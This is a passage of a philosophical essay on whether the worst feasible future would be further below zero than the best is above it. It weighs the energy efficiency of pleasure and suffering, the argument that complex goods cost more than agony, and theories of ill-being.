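The scale also needs a zero. Tomasik describes a simple learning program whose rewards range from 0 to 1. If 0.5 is neutral, a reward of 0.7 makes up for a reward of 0.3. If 1 is neutral, nearly everything that happens to the program is suffering. The program's behaviour can't show which is right, because adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change what it does. Beings who can compare an experience with having no experience might be able to set a zero that way, but hedonium may be too simple to make that comparison.

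Shulman knew that measuring pleasure and pain involves definitions and moral judgments, but he thought the symmetry "does seem to hold" by measures such as agents' choices and the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved. Knutsson wishes Shulman had explained this further. Counting the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain requires already knowing what equal amounts are. The only choices we can observe are those of living humans and animals, whose pains Shulman himself thinks evolution has made stronger.

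Choices show that pleasure and pain are comparable in practice. Mice will cross an electrified surface to reach tastier food, as Shulman has pointed out, and people do painful work for money and go through childbirth to have children. But choices are less reliable as measurements of pleasure and pain. Tomasik gives the example of people who inject drugs with needles that may carry HIV, although the pleasure is surely smaller than the suffering they risk. Comparisons of the brain processes and learning algorithms behind pleasure and pain suggest a rough symmetry in principle, according to Tomasik, but they don't measure H or D.

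### Intensity and the cost of the machines

Knutsson distinguishes efficiency from intensity. H could equal D even if the worst possible pain were far more intense than the best possible pleasure. Dolorium might produce its dolors through a few unbearable experiences, while hedonium might produce its hedons through a huge number of mild ones. Nobody knows whether a few intense experiences or many mild ones would be more efficient, for either pleasure or pain.

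For a classical utilitarian this makes no difference, since only the total of pleasure minus pain matters. But many people think that an hour of agony is worse than any number of slight itches, and for them equal totals may differ greatly in value. They could accept H = D and still have a k well above 1, because their *w* is higher: it takes more than one faint hedon to make up for a dolor of agony. So the objection doesn't refute Shulman's thesis, but it limits what follows from it to people who care only about totals.

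Knutsson's other caution, about the resources needed to develop the machines, seems to matter little at the scale of the best and worst futures. Even if designing hedonium took a million times as much energy as designing dolorium, a civilization would need to design it only once and could then use the design across a galaxy.

Unlike design work, manufacturing has to be repeated for every machine. Suppose each machine uses 100 joules to run over its lifetime, and building one takes 100 joules for pleasure but 25 for pain. A hedon then takes 200 ÷ 125, or 1.6 times, as much energy as a dolor, even though the machines are equally efficient once they are running. The gap shrinks the longer the machines last. If each used 10,000 joules to run, the ratio would be about 1.007. The difficulty of design could still affect how likely each future is, because a small group with limited technology might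 learn how to make dolorium long before anyone knew how to make hedonium.

### Whether symmetry is the right default

Vinding asks why anyone should accept the phrase "by symmetry". He thinks Shulman's post assumes the symmetry without defending it. A defender could answer that symmetry is the default and needs little defence. Evolution explains why human pain is stronger than human pleasure, and given that explanation there seems to be no more reason to expect D to exceed H than the reverse.

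Vinding has a good reply, which is that the theories philosophers have held lean towards D being larger than H. They range from views on which pleasure and pain are symmetrical to views on which pain can be much greater than pleasure, and hardly anyone has defended the opposite asymmetry. Epicureans, for example, thought that the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. Someone who gives each theory some credence should therefore expect D to be somewhat larger.

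The size of the gap between the best and worst futures' distances from zero depends on how much credence someone gives to Epicurean views, which hold that no state is better than being free of pain. Suppose someone is 90% confident that a joule can yield one hedon or one dolor, and gives 10% to an Epicurean view, on which a joule can yield one dolor but nothing positive. This person expects 0.9 units of good or 1 unit of bad per joule, so the worst future is only about 11% further from zero than the best. The gap is wide only if the credence in Epicurean views is large. Vinding reports that he and others who have looked closely at their own experience find those views convincing, including the meditator Roger Thisdell, who has had many states of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is something positive. But introspection seems to lead other people to the opposite conclusion, and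 it is unclear how to settle the disagreement.

Shulman had written that great pains combined with much more intense pleasures could be "satisfying on balance". Vinding asks who would be satisfied. A person in extreme agony may declare that nothing could make up for it, and anyone who counts the whole as good has to override that judgment. Toby Ord, a philosopher who defends classical utilitarianism against views that give priority to suffering, thinks that critics of this balancing also override people's judgments, by giving their suffering more weight than it has on their own scale. He compares this to saying that mushrooms are bad for other people because you dislike them.

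People don't weigh pleasure against suffering on a single scale. Tomasik observes that someone under torture might give up all future pleasure to make it stop, while someone in extreme bliss might accept an eternity of suffering to make it last. A person who weighs the trade calmly beforehand is in neither state. Tomasik concludes that there is no impartial point from which to judge, and he sides with the person in agony. The bliss case seems to answer Vinding's objection as far as it relies on what people say in the moment, since by the same test nothing could make up for the loss of extreme bliss.

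Vinding also argues that if pleasure can make up for pain, it must in theory be right to torture some people for the enjoyment of enough others. Defenders of that view often reply that nobody should do this in practice, which he rightly thinks misses the point. Tomasik tests the same intuition with a button that would create one mind in torture and two in equally intense bliss. He would not press it, and he suspects that at least half of people would agree with him. Anyone who refuses because they think the torture outweighs the bliss of both other minds has a *w* above 2. Others might refuse because pressing the button seems unfair to the one who suffers, or because they don't want to be responsible for the torture. All of these refusals are compatible with H = D, since the bliss is stipulated to be as intense as the torture.

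### What a better-informed person would think

Tomasik put a version of this point to Shulman in a comment on the original post, saying that he would still care more about extreme suffering than extreme happiness even if the two were equally intense. Shulman replied that people have little experience of extreme pleasure, and that a version of Tomasik who had felt both extremes would be "less negative-skewed".

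Tomasik answers in *Is my suffering focus a bias*, an essay on his site Reducing Suffering. He accepts that experiencing extreme happiness would probably change his mind, but he doubts that this would be because he had learned something. Extreme happiness consists largely of a strong motivation to stay happy, and some of that motivation would probably remain afterwards. Similarly, someone who had once felt an overwhelming desire to make paperclips might care more about paperclips afterwards. Tomasik compares the experience to a pill that Gandhi would refuse to take because it would make him want to commit murder.

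This is a good reason to distrust some changes of mind, but it seems to prove too much. By the same argument, someone who had never felt serious pain could refuse to learn what torture is like because it would only alter their motives. Shulman has used the similar example of pain asymbolia in online discussion. People with this condition recognize pain but are not bothered by it, and few would say they are entitled to ignore the suffering of others. A person born deaf should not conclude that music is worthless either. Lacking an experience seems to be a poor reason to dismiss a good if it is a poor reason to dismiss an evil.

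Vinding adds that most people have not felt the worst suffering either, so inexperience affects their judgment of suffering as well as happiness. He also thinks evolution may bias people towards accepting the symmetry. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues that humans have an "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to go on living, which could make people too ready to believe that happiness makes up for suffering. If so, evolution has biased human judgment both for and against the symmetry, and it is hard to say which bias is stronger.

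The essay on Reducing Suffering raises a further problem for pluralists who rely on Shulman's explanation. Evolution gave people a strong horror of pain because it was useful, but it gave them a love of variety for the same reason. Boredom leads animals to explore, for example, and tiring of one food leads them to eat others that contain different nutrients. If an evolutionary origin discredits the horror of pain, it should also discredit the love of variety. A pluralist who dismisses the fear of extreme suffering as a bias but insists that the best future must be diverse needs to explain why the two attitudes should be treated differently.

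Tomasik imagines a hedonist named Shu who welcomes this result. She discards both attitudes and wants to turn the reachable universe into a uniform mass of the greatest pleasure. But Shu's concern for pleasure also has an evolutionary origin, and she has turned something evolution made her want for herself into a value for the whole universe. Tomasik concludes that moral views are biases that people choose to keep. Shu could reply that pleasure is different because its goodness is apparent to anyone who feels it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends a similar view in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, where she argues that the concepts of good and bad come from how pleasure and pain feel. If she is right, hedonists have a reason to keep their concern for pleasure while discarding other attitudes. Someone who thinks the importance of friendship is just as apparent will not be persuaded.

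### The price of the reply

A hedonist who answers the argument from complexity in this way has to accept that, in the best use of the universe's resources, nobody would know anyone else, finish a piece of work or remember the day before. On this view, a civilization of people with rich and happy lives should turn itself into hedonium if doing so would increase total pleasure.

Shulman does not recommend this, although he defends the claim that pleasure and pain are equally efficient. In comments on the EA Forum, he writes that human morality includes ways for people with different values to live together, which most forms of utilitarianism leave out. He thinks most of these theories, if followed with unlimited power, would require outcomes ruinous to nearly everyone now alive. Classical hedonistic utilitarianism, for instance, could lead to every living thing losing its means of subsistence.

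A hedonist can agree that nobody should impose such a future on others and still think it would be the best one. Anyone who thinks it would be a waste even if everyone had freely chosen it can accept that H = D, but has no reason to conclude that producing good takes as few resources as producing suffering.

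## 2022 to 2024: the argument that complex goods cost more than agony

Some people would regard a universe of hedonium as a waste and care about other goods instead. Between 2022 and 2024, three writers on the long-term future argued that these goods probably take far more resources to produce than suffering does.

The idea had already appeared in a 2017 online discussion, where one participant suggested that pain is easier to achieve than what humans value. Wei Dai replied that the extra things people want might be complex without needing much more mass or energy. The participant doubted this, reasoning that pain is only an internal state, while human values partly concern the outside world and so should take far more resources to satisfy. Dai's point is still the main difficulty for the argument.

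### Anthis, Gloor and Chi

Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, included the argument in *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (30 June 2022), in a long table of considerations about whether human expansion into space would be good. Under "Complexity Asymmetry", Anthis writes that disvalue "may be simpler and thus easier to produce and more common than value". Anthis calls this a variation on the Anna Karenina principle, the idea that success requires many things to go right, while any one of many faults can cause failure. The name comes from the first line of Tolstoy's novel, and Anthis finds the idea as early as Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Anthis has never heard of anyone who believes the opposite, that good is simpler, though it might be true.

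The Anna Karenina principle explains why bad outcomes might be more common than good ones, but not why they would take fewer resources. A house has many ways to flood and few ways to stay dry, so neglected houses tend to flood, but a dry house doesn't necessarily use more energy than a flooded one. How often things go wrong affects how likely each future is, but not the cost ratio, which depends on energy use.

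Anthis discusses energy in other entries of the table. In one, Anthis raises the possibility that a joule yields more disvalue than value, and notes that when people imagine trading intense pleasure for intense pain, the pain tends to seem larger. In another, Anthis mentions that someone might value dolorium and hedonium at a ratio of one to one or a hundred to one. Anthis warns that these entries overlap with most of the others, so readers could easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who raises their estimate of k because pain is simple, then again because imagined agonies seem larger than imagined joys, may be relying on the same intuition both times.

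Lukas Gloor, who developed tranquilism, gave a more concrete reason to expect complex goods to take more resources to produce than suffering. In an essay encouraging AI alignment researchers to work on s-risks, he wrote that it seems possible to "pack" more bad things into a dystopia than good things into a utopia. He explained why in a February 2024 comment on Chi (2024), *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*. Gloor imagines a future in which everyone lives in a private experience machine. Each life is happy and varied, but the machines follow much the same template, and the other characters exist only while the person is interacting with them, so a friend who talks about her weekend never experienced it. Gloor thinks this would be better than a world of rats on heroin, but that many people would still find it far from ideal, because they want their friends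 to be real minds with real memories. He says a world with such friends, whether physical or virtual, presumably can't hold minds as densely as a dystopia can. A dystopia can be repetitive, and its victims can be alone and without choices, which might make it even worse.

Chi Nguyen, who had earlier worked on s-risk reduction at the Center on Long-Term Risk, stated the argument most directly in a post dated 13 February 2024. Chi often met people who thought that the best things were a mixture of meaning, friendship, love, child-rearing and beauty, and that the best futures were roughly as good as the worst were bad. Chi thinks these two beliefs fit together badly, because most people who hold the first also think that extreme pain is simple and extremely bad. "On first pass", then, the complex goods seem much less energy-efficient than suffering, so the worst futures could be much worse than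 the best are good. Chi says this doesn't apply to people who think the worst suffering is complex too.

Chi describes the post as a quick note that makes no attempt at rigour. It gives two other arguments for giving s-risks more weight, one from moral uncertainty and one from preferences, but Chi considers the argument from complexity the most important because so many people have the intuition that value is complex.

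The argument from preferences is that if satisfying a new person's preferences is good in itself, an ideal future might contain vast numbers of people who crave green cubes and get them. Chi finds that bizarre, and suggests that the natural starting point for people who care about preferences is anti-frustrationism. This is the view that a future person's unsatisfied preferences are bad, but their satisfied ones are not a good that anyone has reason to create. On this view, the best future would be worth no more than an empty one, even if green cubes took no resources to produce. Chi is much less confident in this argument than in the first, and mentions that there may be ways around it.

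### The argument step by step

Neither Anthis, Gloor nor Chi wrote out every step. A version that fills the gaps has five premises:

1. The best things are complex, and simple pleasure is worth much less than equally intense suffering is bad.
2. The worst thing, extreme suffering, is simple, and it is extremely bad even when nothing else accompanies it.
3. Complex things take more resources to produce than simple ones.
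4. Complex goods are not so much more valuable that they make up for the extra resources.
5. The amount of good or bad that a civilization can produce grows in proportion to the resources it uses.

So k is above 1, and the worst feasible future is further below zero than the best is above it.

Without the second half of the first premise, a civilization could produce hedonium instead of friendship, and the energy friendship takes would not matter. A hedonist who thinks pleasure and pain weigh the same rejects the first premise. Some people reject the second premise, including calebp, a commenter on Chi's post who thought that hostility and hate are as complex as friendship and love.

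Chi posted *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk* on LessWrong ten days later, and a reader there rejected the fourth. The reader suspected that complex goods contain more value than simple goods or simple evils do. In the reader's own life, joy, satisfaction and optimism had lasted far longer than simple pleasures and pains, and even depression and worry had not usually made life bad overall. The reply was that this might be true now, but that someone trying to maximize complex good might still create less value than the disvalue created by someone trying to maximize simple suffering.

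The reply is right that present lives are poor evidence about optimized futures, since nobody designed the present world to produce as much good or suffering as possible. But the reader's suggestion could still be true. If a complex good took a hundred times as much energy as a moment of agony and was a thousand times as valuable as the agony was bad, producing the good would be ten times more efficient. This could happen if the good were one of Moore's organic unities, whose value can far exceed that of their parts. A defender of the argument needs a reason to think value doesn't grow this fast, and Chi doesn't give one.

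### Two meanings of "complex"

The third premise is that complex things take more resources. Chi supports it by saying that people commonly define complexity as computational complexity, "which translates directly to energy-efficiency". On that definition, complex things do use more energy, at least on the same kind of hardware. But then showing that friendship is complex would require knowing how much computation it takes, not just that it has many parts.

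Yudkowsky, who helped make complexity of value a familiar idea, uses a different measure. He says that what we want AIs to want is complicated "in the Kolmogorov-complexity sense". The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, regardless of how long the program runs or how much energy it uses.

The two measures can differ greatly. A list of a million random digits has no pattern that would allow a shorter description, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole list, about 400 kilobytes of data. Yet an ordinary computer can print the list in a moment, using very little energy. The instruction to count from 1 to 10<sup>30</sup>, one number at a time, fits on a single line, but a computer that counted a billion billion numbers every second would need about 32,000 years to finish.

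It would take a great deal of data to specify the thousands of jokes, quarrels and half-remembered holidays that two old friends share. But most of these memories are in storage at any given time, and storing a memory can take far less energy than thinking about it. "As much pain as possible, for as long as possible" is a short description of agony, but nobody knows how much computation a mind has to do in each second of extreme pain. If it has to do a lot, agony could take a lot of energy to produce despite its short description.

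Description length also matters less as the scale grows. Once a civilization has a full description of a good world, it can reuse it as many times as it likes, just as it can reuse a design for hedonium. But it has to spend resources again to run every hour of every life.

The argument needs more than Yudkowsky's point that human values are hard to specify. It also needs the claim that a good life has many parts that must be active at the same time. This is plausible for some goods. Someone enjoying Beethoven's Fifth in the way Moore described has to hear, understand and feel all at once, and a brain does more work to do this than to hear a single note. But someone who knows quantum mechanics still knows it while asleep, and it is much less clear that knowledge or friendship improves a person's life only while they are using the knowledge or thinking about their friends.

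### What could make complex goods expensive

The largest difference in resources probably comes from the size of the mind needed. Loving someone or trying to finish a novel takes memory, language, perception and some understanding of other people. Pain may take much less. If a small part of a mind can suffer as badly as a whole person, a civilization could run many such fragments on the energy one person needs.

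It is unclear how small the fragments could be. People with pain asymbolia recognize pain without being bothered by it, which suggests that agony requires more than a pain signal. A fragment would also have to mind the pain and want it to stop, and perhaps grasp that it isn't stopping. If the worst suffering involves despair, the fragment would need whatever despair requires too, which would make it more like a whole mind.

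A good life may also need surroundings. A private experience machine only has to generate what one person sees and hears. In a shared world, if one person moves a chair, everyone else has to find it in its new place, and a forest that someone planted years ago has to have grown since. Pain needs no surroundings, or at most very simple ones.

Most of the energy added by Gloor's requirement of real companions goes into additional good lives. Suppose Ana and Ben are friends, and each takes as much energy to run as a whole mind. If Ben were only a character in Ana's simulation, the energy used to run him would all count toward Ana's life. Because he is real, that energy gives him a good life, with Ana as his companion. A world of two people uses twice as much energy as a world of one and contains two good lives. Companionship therefore raises the energy per life only by what the minds use to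 communicate and to wait for each other. Convincing fakes might even use more energy per good life than real companions, if imitating a friend takes nearly as much computation as running one.

Varied experiences could take more energy to produce because they need more flexible hardware. Engineers can make a chip that does a single calculation far more efficiently than a general-purpose processor, as they have for bitcoin mining. If dolorium consisted of one experience repeated forever, its designers could build hardware for that experience alone. A mind that learns, travels and changes its interests needs hardware that can do many different things, and this flexibility takes energy even when the mind isn't using it.

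### What could make them cheaper

Some goods take a lot of resources to produce only the first time. A mathematician might spend ten years on a proof that a million people can then learn in an afternoon, and a composer doesn't have to write a symphony again for each new listener. If knowledge and the enjoyment of beauty are good in themselves, a civilization could make the discoveries once and let everyone benefit. Each person would still need a mind able to understand the proof or follow the music, so copying saves the resources needed for discovery but not those needed for the audience. Copying also works badly for achievement, because proving a theorem may be less of an achievement if someone has already proved it.

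The same applies to the surroundings. A world that takes as much energy as a thousand minds would account for almost all the energy used if one person lived in it, but would add only 0.1% to the energy used per life if a million people did.

Offering choices may take less energy than Gloor's description suggests. He counts freedom among the things that are hard to fit into a utopia, but a simulated world only has to compute the path that a person actually takes. In a video game, for example, the designers offer many rooms, but the computer draws only the one that the player enters. Some of the world has to be stored in advance, but storing unused data takes little energy.

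A civilization could also redesign the people. Shulman and Bostrom suggested that designers might find more efficient versions of the constituents of friendship, and a mind that was good at friendship might not need some parts of a human brain, such as those that control breathing and balance. Engineers could make agony more efficient too, so the cost ratio falls only if they can trim friendship by a larger factor than suffering. There may be more to trim from a whole mind, but whoever wants to produce suffering can start from a fragment of a mind that has little left to remove.

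### An estimate with invented numbers

No one has measured any of these resource requirements, but an example can show which of them matter most. Suppose that running a whole mind takes 100 joules an hour, that agony needs 1% of a mind, and that a rich life needs a whole mind plus 50% more energy for its surroundings. An hour of agony then takes 1 joule, and an hour of rich life takes 150. If an hour of the rich life is as good as an hour of the agony is bad, k is 150.

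Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | Agony (minds) | Rich life (minds) | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1.5 | 150 |
| A hundred people share surroundings that served one | 0.01 | 1.005 | about 100 |
| Agony needs a tenth of a mind | 0.1 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Agony needs a whole mind | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Engineers make rich lives ten times cheaper, and agony no cheaper | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15 |
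| An hour of rich life is as good as ten hours of agony are bad | 0.01 | 1.5 | 15 |

The surroundings hardly matter here, because k would only fall to 100 even if they took no resources. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assumption that 1% of a mind can suffer as much as a whole one. If only a complete person can be in agony, k is 1.5 and the gap between the best and worst futures is modest. So if these numbers are roughly right, Gloor's point about shared worlds and real companions seems less important to the argument than the claim that pain is simple.

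The last row covers the LessWrong reader's view. In general, if an hour of rich life is as good as *m* hours of agony are bad, k is 150 ÷ *m*. The reader would need *m* to be above 150 for the best future to be further from zero than the worst, which would mean accepting more than six days of continuous agony for one hour of the best kind of life. Few people would agree to this trade, but few could imagine an hour of the best life that a civilization with a galaxy's resources could design.

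A fragment's agony may also not count as much as a person's. If 1% of a mind could feel only 1% as much pain, producing a given amount of agony would take about as much energy in a fragment as in a whole mind. The estimate assumes that the intensity of pain doesn't depend on the size of the mind, and people who study consciousness disagree about such questions.

### The ceiling on k

An estimate of 150 holds only if nothing better than the rich life is available, and pluralists who value pleasure can always choose hedonium instead.

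Let a joule of dolorium have a value of −1, and let *w* be the value of a joule of hedonium. A pluralist who thinks a joule of bliss is a tenth as good as a joule of agony is bad has a *w* of 0.1. (In the discussion of Shulman's thesis, *w* was the number of hedons that make up for one dolor. For a hedonist who accepts H = D, the two numbers are inverses.) Let *c* be the value of a joule spent on the most efficient complex good. A civilization aiming at good will choose the option with the higher value per joule, so the efficiency of good is the larger of *w* and *c*. Since k is 1 divided by that efficiency, it can't be more than 1/*w*, no matter how small *c* is.

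In the example, *c* is 1/150, or about 0.0067. If someone's *w* is 0.1, hedonium is fifteen times as efficient as rich lives, so *k* is 10. If it is 0.01, hedonium is still the better choice, and *k* is 100. Only someone whose *w* is below 0.0067 would choose the rich lives, and for them *k* is 150. They would have to believe that 150 joules of bliss would not make up for one joule of agony.

This is awkward for many pluralists. If they give simple bliss a substantial value, k is moderate, but the best use of nearly all resources is the uniform hedonium they hoped to avoid. If they think hedonium is almost worthless, the best future can still be devoted to friendship and knowledge, but they have to accept that the worst future may be a hundred or more times as far from zero as the best. The ceiling is a good reply to the claim that k must be enormous because friendship takes a lot of energy,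 but it doesn't help someone who finds hedonium repugnant.

Chi's argument doesn't require an enormous k. A pluralist with a *w* of 0.5 would have a ceiling of only 2, but would still have some reason to think the worst future is further from zero than the best.

### Whether values add up

The ceiling assumes that values add up, so that a billion joules of bliss are worth a billion times as much as one. Anyone who believes in organic unities can deny this, which would remove the ceiling. Each moment of bliss could have a *w* of 0.1 while a universe containing nothing else was worth almost nothing, because it lacked variety or because nobody in it knew anyone else.

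Organic unities can also lower k. Suppose an hour of rich life takes 150 joules, and adding 1 joule of intense pleasure doubles its value. Then 151 joules produce twice the value, so k falls from 150 to about 75. Moore thought that pleasure improves good wholes by more than it is worth alone, but that pain does not worsen bad wholes in a comparable way. Anyone who appeals to organic unities to remove the ceiling should accept that they may also make complex goods more efficient.

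Suppose a computer runs the same hour of agony a million times, identical in every detail, and no run affects another. On one view this is a million hours of suffering, and on another it is only one, because exact repeats add nothing. The same two views are possible about joy, and if a person takes the same view of both, repetition alone gives them no reason to think k is high. Even if exact duplicates count for nothing, they are easy to avoid. Forty yes-or-no details, such as whether the pain starts on the left or the right, are enough to make about a trillion different agonies, or as many different joys.

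Someone could hold instead that repetition reduces the value of joy but not the badness of agony. Gloor's remark that repetition may make a dystopia more horrifying offers some support for this view. Repetition probably does make things worse for a victim who remembers the previous day's torture. But memory takes energy, and the dolorium that takes the least energy to produce would have none, so no copy would dread the next hour. Copies in a universe of hedonium would not get bored either. The feeling that a billion identical joys are a waste comes from imagining them from outside, and Christiano's explanation of boredom, that it kept animals from getting stuck on useless rewards, is some reason to doubt that feeling. A person who still trusts it can add it to their values, but much of the argument then depends on it.

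If repeated good lives add nothing, and people also think lives must differ in important ways to count as different, the fifth premise might fail for goods while holding for suffering. Suppose only 100 hours of rich life in the earlier example were different enough to count. With 15,000 joules, the worst future would still be 150 times as far from zero as the best. With ten times the energy, the civilization could produce 150,000 hours of agony but still only 100 hours of good that counted, so the ratio would be 1,500, and it would keep growing as the civilization expanded. The number of interestingly different lives is presumably vast, so this would happen only at a very large scale, but the best and worst feasible futures are very large.

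### The range and the expectation

A reader of Chi's on the EA Forum, who posts as River, pointed out that decisions should depend on how much happiness and suffering to expect, rather than on how good the best happiness is and how bad the worst suffering is. The worst suffering might outweigh the best happiness even if expected happiness outweighs expected suffering. River was responding to Chi's point about moral uncertainty, but the objection applies equally to the argument about complexity. River also expected happiness to generally outweigh suffering, and doubted that the people in effective altruism who worry most about suffering are representative of the wider population.

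Chi agreed five days later and explained that the post was only about the range. Its purpose was to challenge people who say the range is symmetrical, and none of its points was meant to be decisive for working on s-risks.

If k is 150, the best future is worth 1, the worst is worth −150, and an empty future is worth 0. If the best has a 30% chance, the worst has a 0.1% chance, and the future is otherwise empty, the expected value is 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15. Because this is positive, someone who accepts the whole argument from complexity can still agree with River.

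But the range can matter for priorities even when the expected value is positive. In the same example, replacing the worst future with an empty one adds 0.15 to the expected value for every tenth of a percentage point by which it reduces the chance of the worst. Replacing empty futures with the best one would have to raise the chance of the best by 15 percentage points to add as much. If k were 1, equal changes in the two probabilities would affect the expected value equally. River's objection is therefore a good reply to anyone who concludes from a high k that the future is bad overall. But Chi claimed only that people who think value is complex should give s-risks more weight than they would if the range were symmetrical. That claim holds as long as the worst future isn't so unlikely, or so hard to prevent, that nobody can do much about its probability.

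## The objection that evils are complex too, and the study of ill-being

The argument from complexity requires extreme suffering to be simple. The commenter calebp, replying to Chi, doubted this because each complex good seemed to have an equally complex opposite, such as hostility for friendship and hate for love. To compare them, calebp imagined writing one Python program that makes two robots behave like friends and another that makes them behave like enemies, then measuring the length of each.

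Program length measures how long a description is, not how much energy it takes to run the program, but the objection applies to both. Two enemies who hold a grudge for decades need memory, language and some understanding of each other, just as two friends do, so running them probably takes about as much energy.

Michael St. Jules, another commenter, granted that equally complex evils exist. But nearly everyone agrees that one simple thing, extreme suffering, can be extremely bad, and St. Jules saw no similar agreement about a simple good. Many people would discount someone's joy at being loved if the partner were only pretending, or were a simulation with no feelings. They would discount suffering that rests on a similar mistake much less, if at all. If a father is in agony because he wrongly believes his daughter has died, the mistake hardly makes his agony less bad for him. So delighting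 someone in a solitary experience machine might not be very good, even though torturing them in one is very bad.

Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, finds the same asymmetry in L. W. Sumner's well-known theory of welfare, which holds that people are well off when they are happy, provided that they are also informed and autonomous. Mathison thinks these two conditions may be plausible for welfare but are implausible for its opposite, since someone who is miserable because of a lie is still badly off.

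### The most efficient evil

A civilization that aimed at harm would choose whatever produces the most harm per joule. If hostility is bad as well as complex, the civilization has one more option, but it can still choose agony. So k will stay the same if agony does more harm per joule, and will be higher if hostility does. The discovery of a complex evil therefore can't lower k by itself.

The objection can still succeed if it changes what people think about agony or goods. Someone might decide that bare agony isn't so bad, because the worst suffering requires despair or humiliation. Or they might decide that complex goods and complex evils both matter so much more than agony that a civilization would produce complex things whether it aimed at good or evil. Either way, they need a view about how bad complex evils are compared with agony.

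### What the opposite of knowledge is

Philosophers have only recently given much attention to ill-being, which is whatever makes a life go badly in itself. Shelly Kagan's *An Introduction to Ill-Being* (2014) argues that most of them had wrongly assumed that a theory of well-being is enough to explain ill-being too. Kagan asks, for example, what the opposite of knowledge is, if knowledge is good in itself.

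It matters whether the opposite of a good is a mere absence or what Kagan calls a "robust" bad, which is bad in its own right and not only worse than some alternative. In Mathison's example, excruciating back pain stops someone on the way to buy an ice cream. They miss the pleasure of the ice cream, which is an absence, and suffer the pain, which is a robust bad. Absences can make a future worth nothing, but only robust bads can make it worse than an empty universe. So if the opposite of friendship is just having no friends, friendlessness doesn't make the worst feasible future any worse.

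Ignorance is a poor candidate for a robust bad, even though it is the obvious opposite of knowledge. In *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, Heathwood (2022) points out that there are infinitely many truths even the most learned person will never know, so if each gap in a person's knowledge were bad in itself, every life would be infinitely bad. Heathwood mentions false belief, unjustified belief, and belief that is both as alternatives. In *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason*, Kauppinen (2022) discusses children whom cults or totalitarian states keep in ignorance or teach a severely distorted picture of the world. Such children need not be unhappy, so anyone who thinks they are still badly off has some reason to believe in epistemic bads.

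Mathison concludes that knowledge has several opposites and only some of them are bad in themselves. He thinks autonomy has no bad opposite, so a person with no control over their life lacks a good but isn't badly off for that reason alone. Heathwood gives the example of having children, which Derek Parfit suggested might be one of the basic goods and which seems to have no opposite, only an absence. So calebp's method of reversing each good to find an equally complex evil doesn't always work.

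*Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* goes further and argues that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects are never bad in themselves, even if knowledge, friendship and achievement are good in themselves. These can still have bad effects, contain bad elements such as distress, or prevent people from getting the corresponding goods. If this is right, a complex evil is only as bad as the suffering and other bads it contains or causes, and a civilization that wanted to do harm could produce the suffering without the rest of it.

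### Failure

Gwen Bradford defends the opposite view about false belief and failure in *Failure*, a chapter of *Ill-Being: Philosophical Perspectives* (2025), edited by Mauro Rossi and Christine Tappolet. Bradford is a perfectionist, so she thinks people fare well by exercising fundamental human capacities, such as reason and the will. Perfectionists have trouble explaining why anything is robustly bad, since the worst a person can do with a capacity is not use it, which has zero value rather than negative value.

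Bradford's solution is that capacities have aims, and reason aims at knowledge. If Sam weighs the evidence well but reaches no conclusion, he has only missed a good. If he instead ends up with a false belief, his reason has produced the wrong kind of thing, which Bradford calls "malfillment" and counts as bad in itself.

Achievement works similarly. Practical reason aims at attaining ends, but someone who doesn't attain an end has not necessarily failed. If a tornado forces the organizers to cancel a marathon just after the start, the runners miss a good, but none of them fails. Bradford thinks people often aim at one thing rather than another, and that they fail when they get the other thing instead. A baker who wants an excellent cake rather than an awful one neither succeeds nor fails by making a passable cake. But if she wants an excellent cake rather than anything inferior, the passable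 cake is a failure.

Bradford thinks most of the value of an achievement lies in the effort, so failing takes away only a little of it, and many failures are good overall because the attempt was worth making. A civilization that wanted to do harm would then have little use for people who strive and fail, since their striving would add value to the world.

Bradford also describes a version on which failure makes the value of the effort negative, so that a lifelong project that fails could be about as bad as a successful one is good. That is roughly what calebp needs, but Bradford suspects that it goes against both perfectionism and intuition.

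How bad a failure is also depends on how much the person cares. Mathison argues that failures are worse the further the outcome is from the goal, but Al Gore's loss of the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes seems worse than a landslide defeat would have been. Bradford explains this by suggesting that Gore may have been especially set against an outcome like the one he got. If strength of feeling can make a failure so much worse, designers could produce bad failures by making simple minds care intensely about trivial things, without giving them complicated projects.

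Bradford's theory may also make pain less simple than it looks. On her account, pain is bad because people have a standing end of feeling good rather than bad. A small fragment of a mind might have no ends, in which case its pain would not be bad for it, though Bradford stresses that ends need not be conscious. Fletcher (2022) argues in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* that Bradford's view still doesn't explain all the pains that are bad for those who feel them. The pain of a creature too simple to have ends seems a natural example. Most people would probably reject the theory before accepting that such a creature's agony doesn't matter.

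### Hostility and betrayal

The opposite of friendship could be loneliness, which involves an absence, or hostility or betrayal. Suppose Maria's closest friend has secretly despised her for years, and Maria never finds out or suffers for it. Someone who thinks this is bad for Maria, and worse than having no friend at all, believes in a robust bad that contains no suffering. On the view in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being*, Maria has only missed a good.

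If undetected betrayal is robustly bad, it may take fewer resources to produce than friendship. Friendship needs two minds that care about each other, but Maria could be just as mistaken about a character in a private simulation with no mind. A civilization could therefore give her a false friend with little more energy than it takes to run her. She would still need to be capable of friendship, which takes a far more complex mind than agony may require.

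### Desires and aversions

Desire theorists usually say that the robust bad is an unsatisfied desire. Kagan objects that someone who wants something and doesn't get it has only missed a good. Heathwood replies by comparing two cloudy days, one on which you don't care about the weather and one on which you want sunshine. The first day is neutral and the second seems worse, so the second seems to contain something robustly bad.

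Heathwood nevertheless concludes, tentatively, that the bad thing is an aversion to something that is actually happening, such as the clouds. One of his reasons is that very simple minds can have aversions. An animal might dislike a taste without being able to imagine not tasting it. Such an animal can't want the taste to stop, but the experience is surely bad for it if experiences it wants are good for it.

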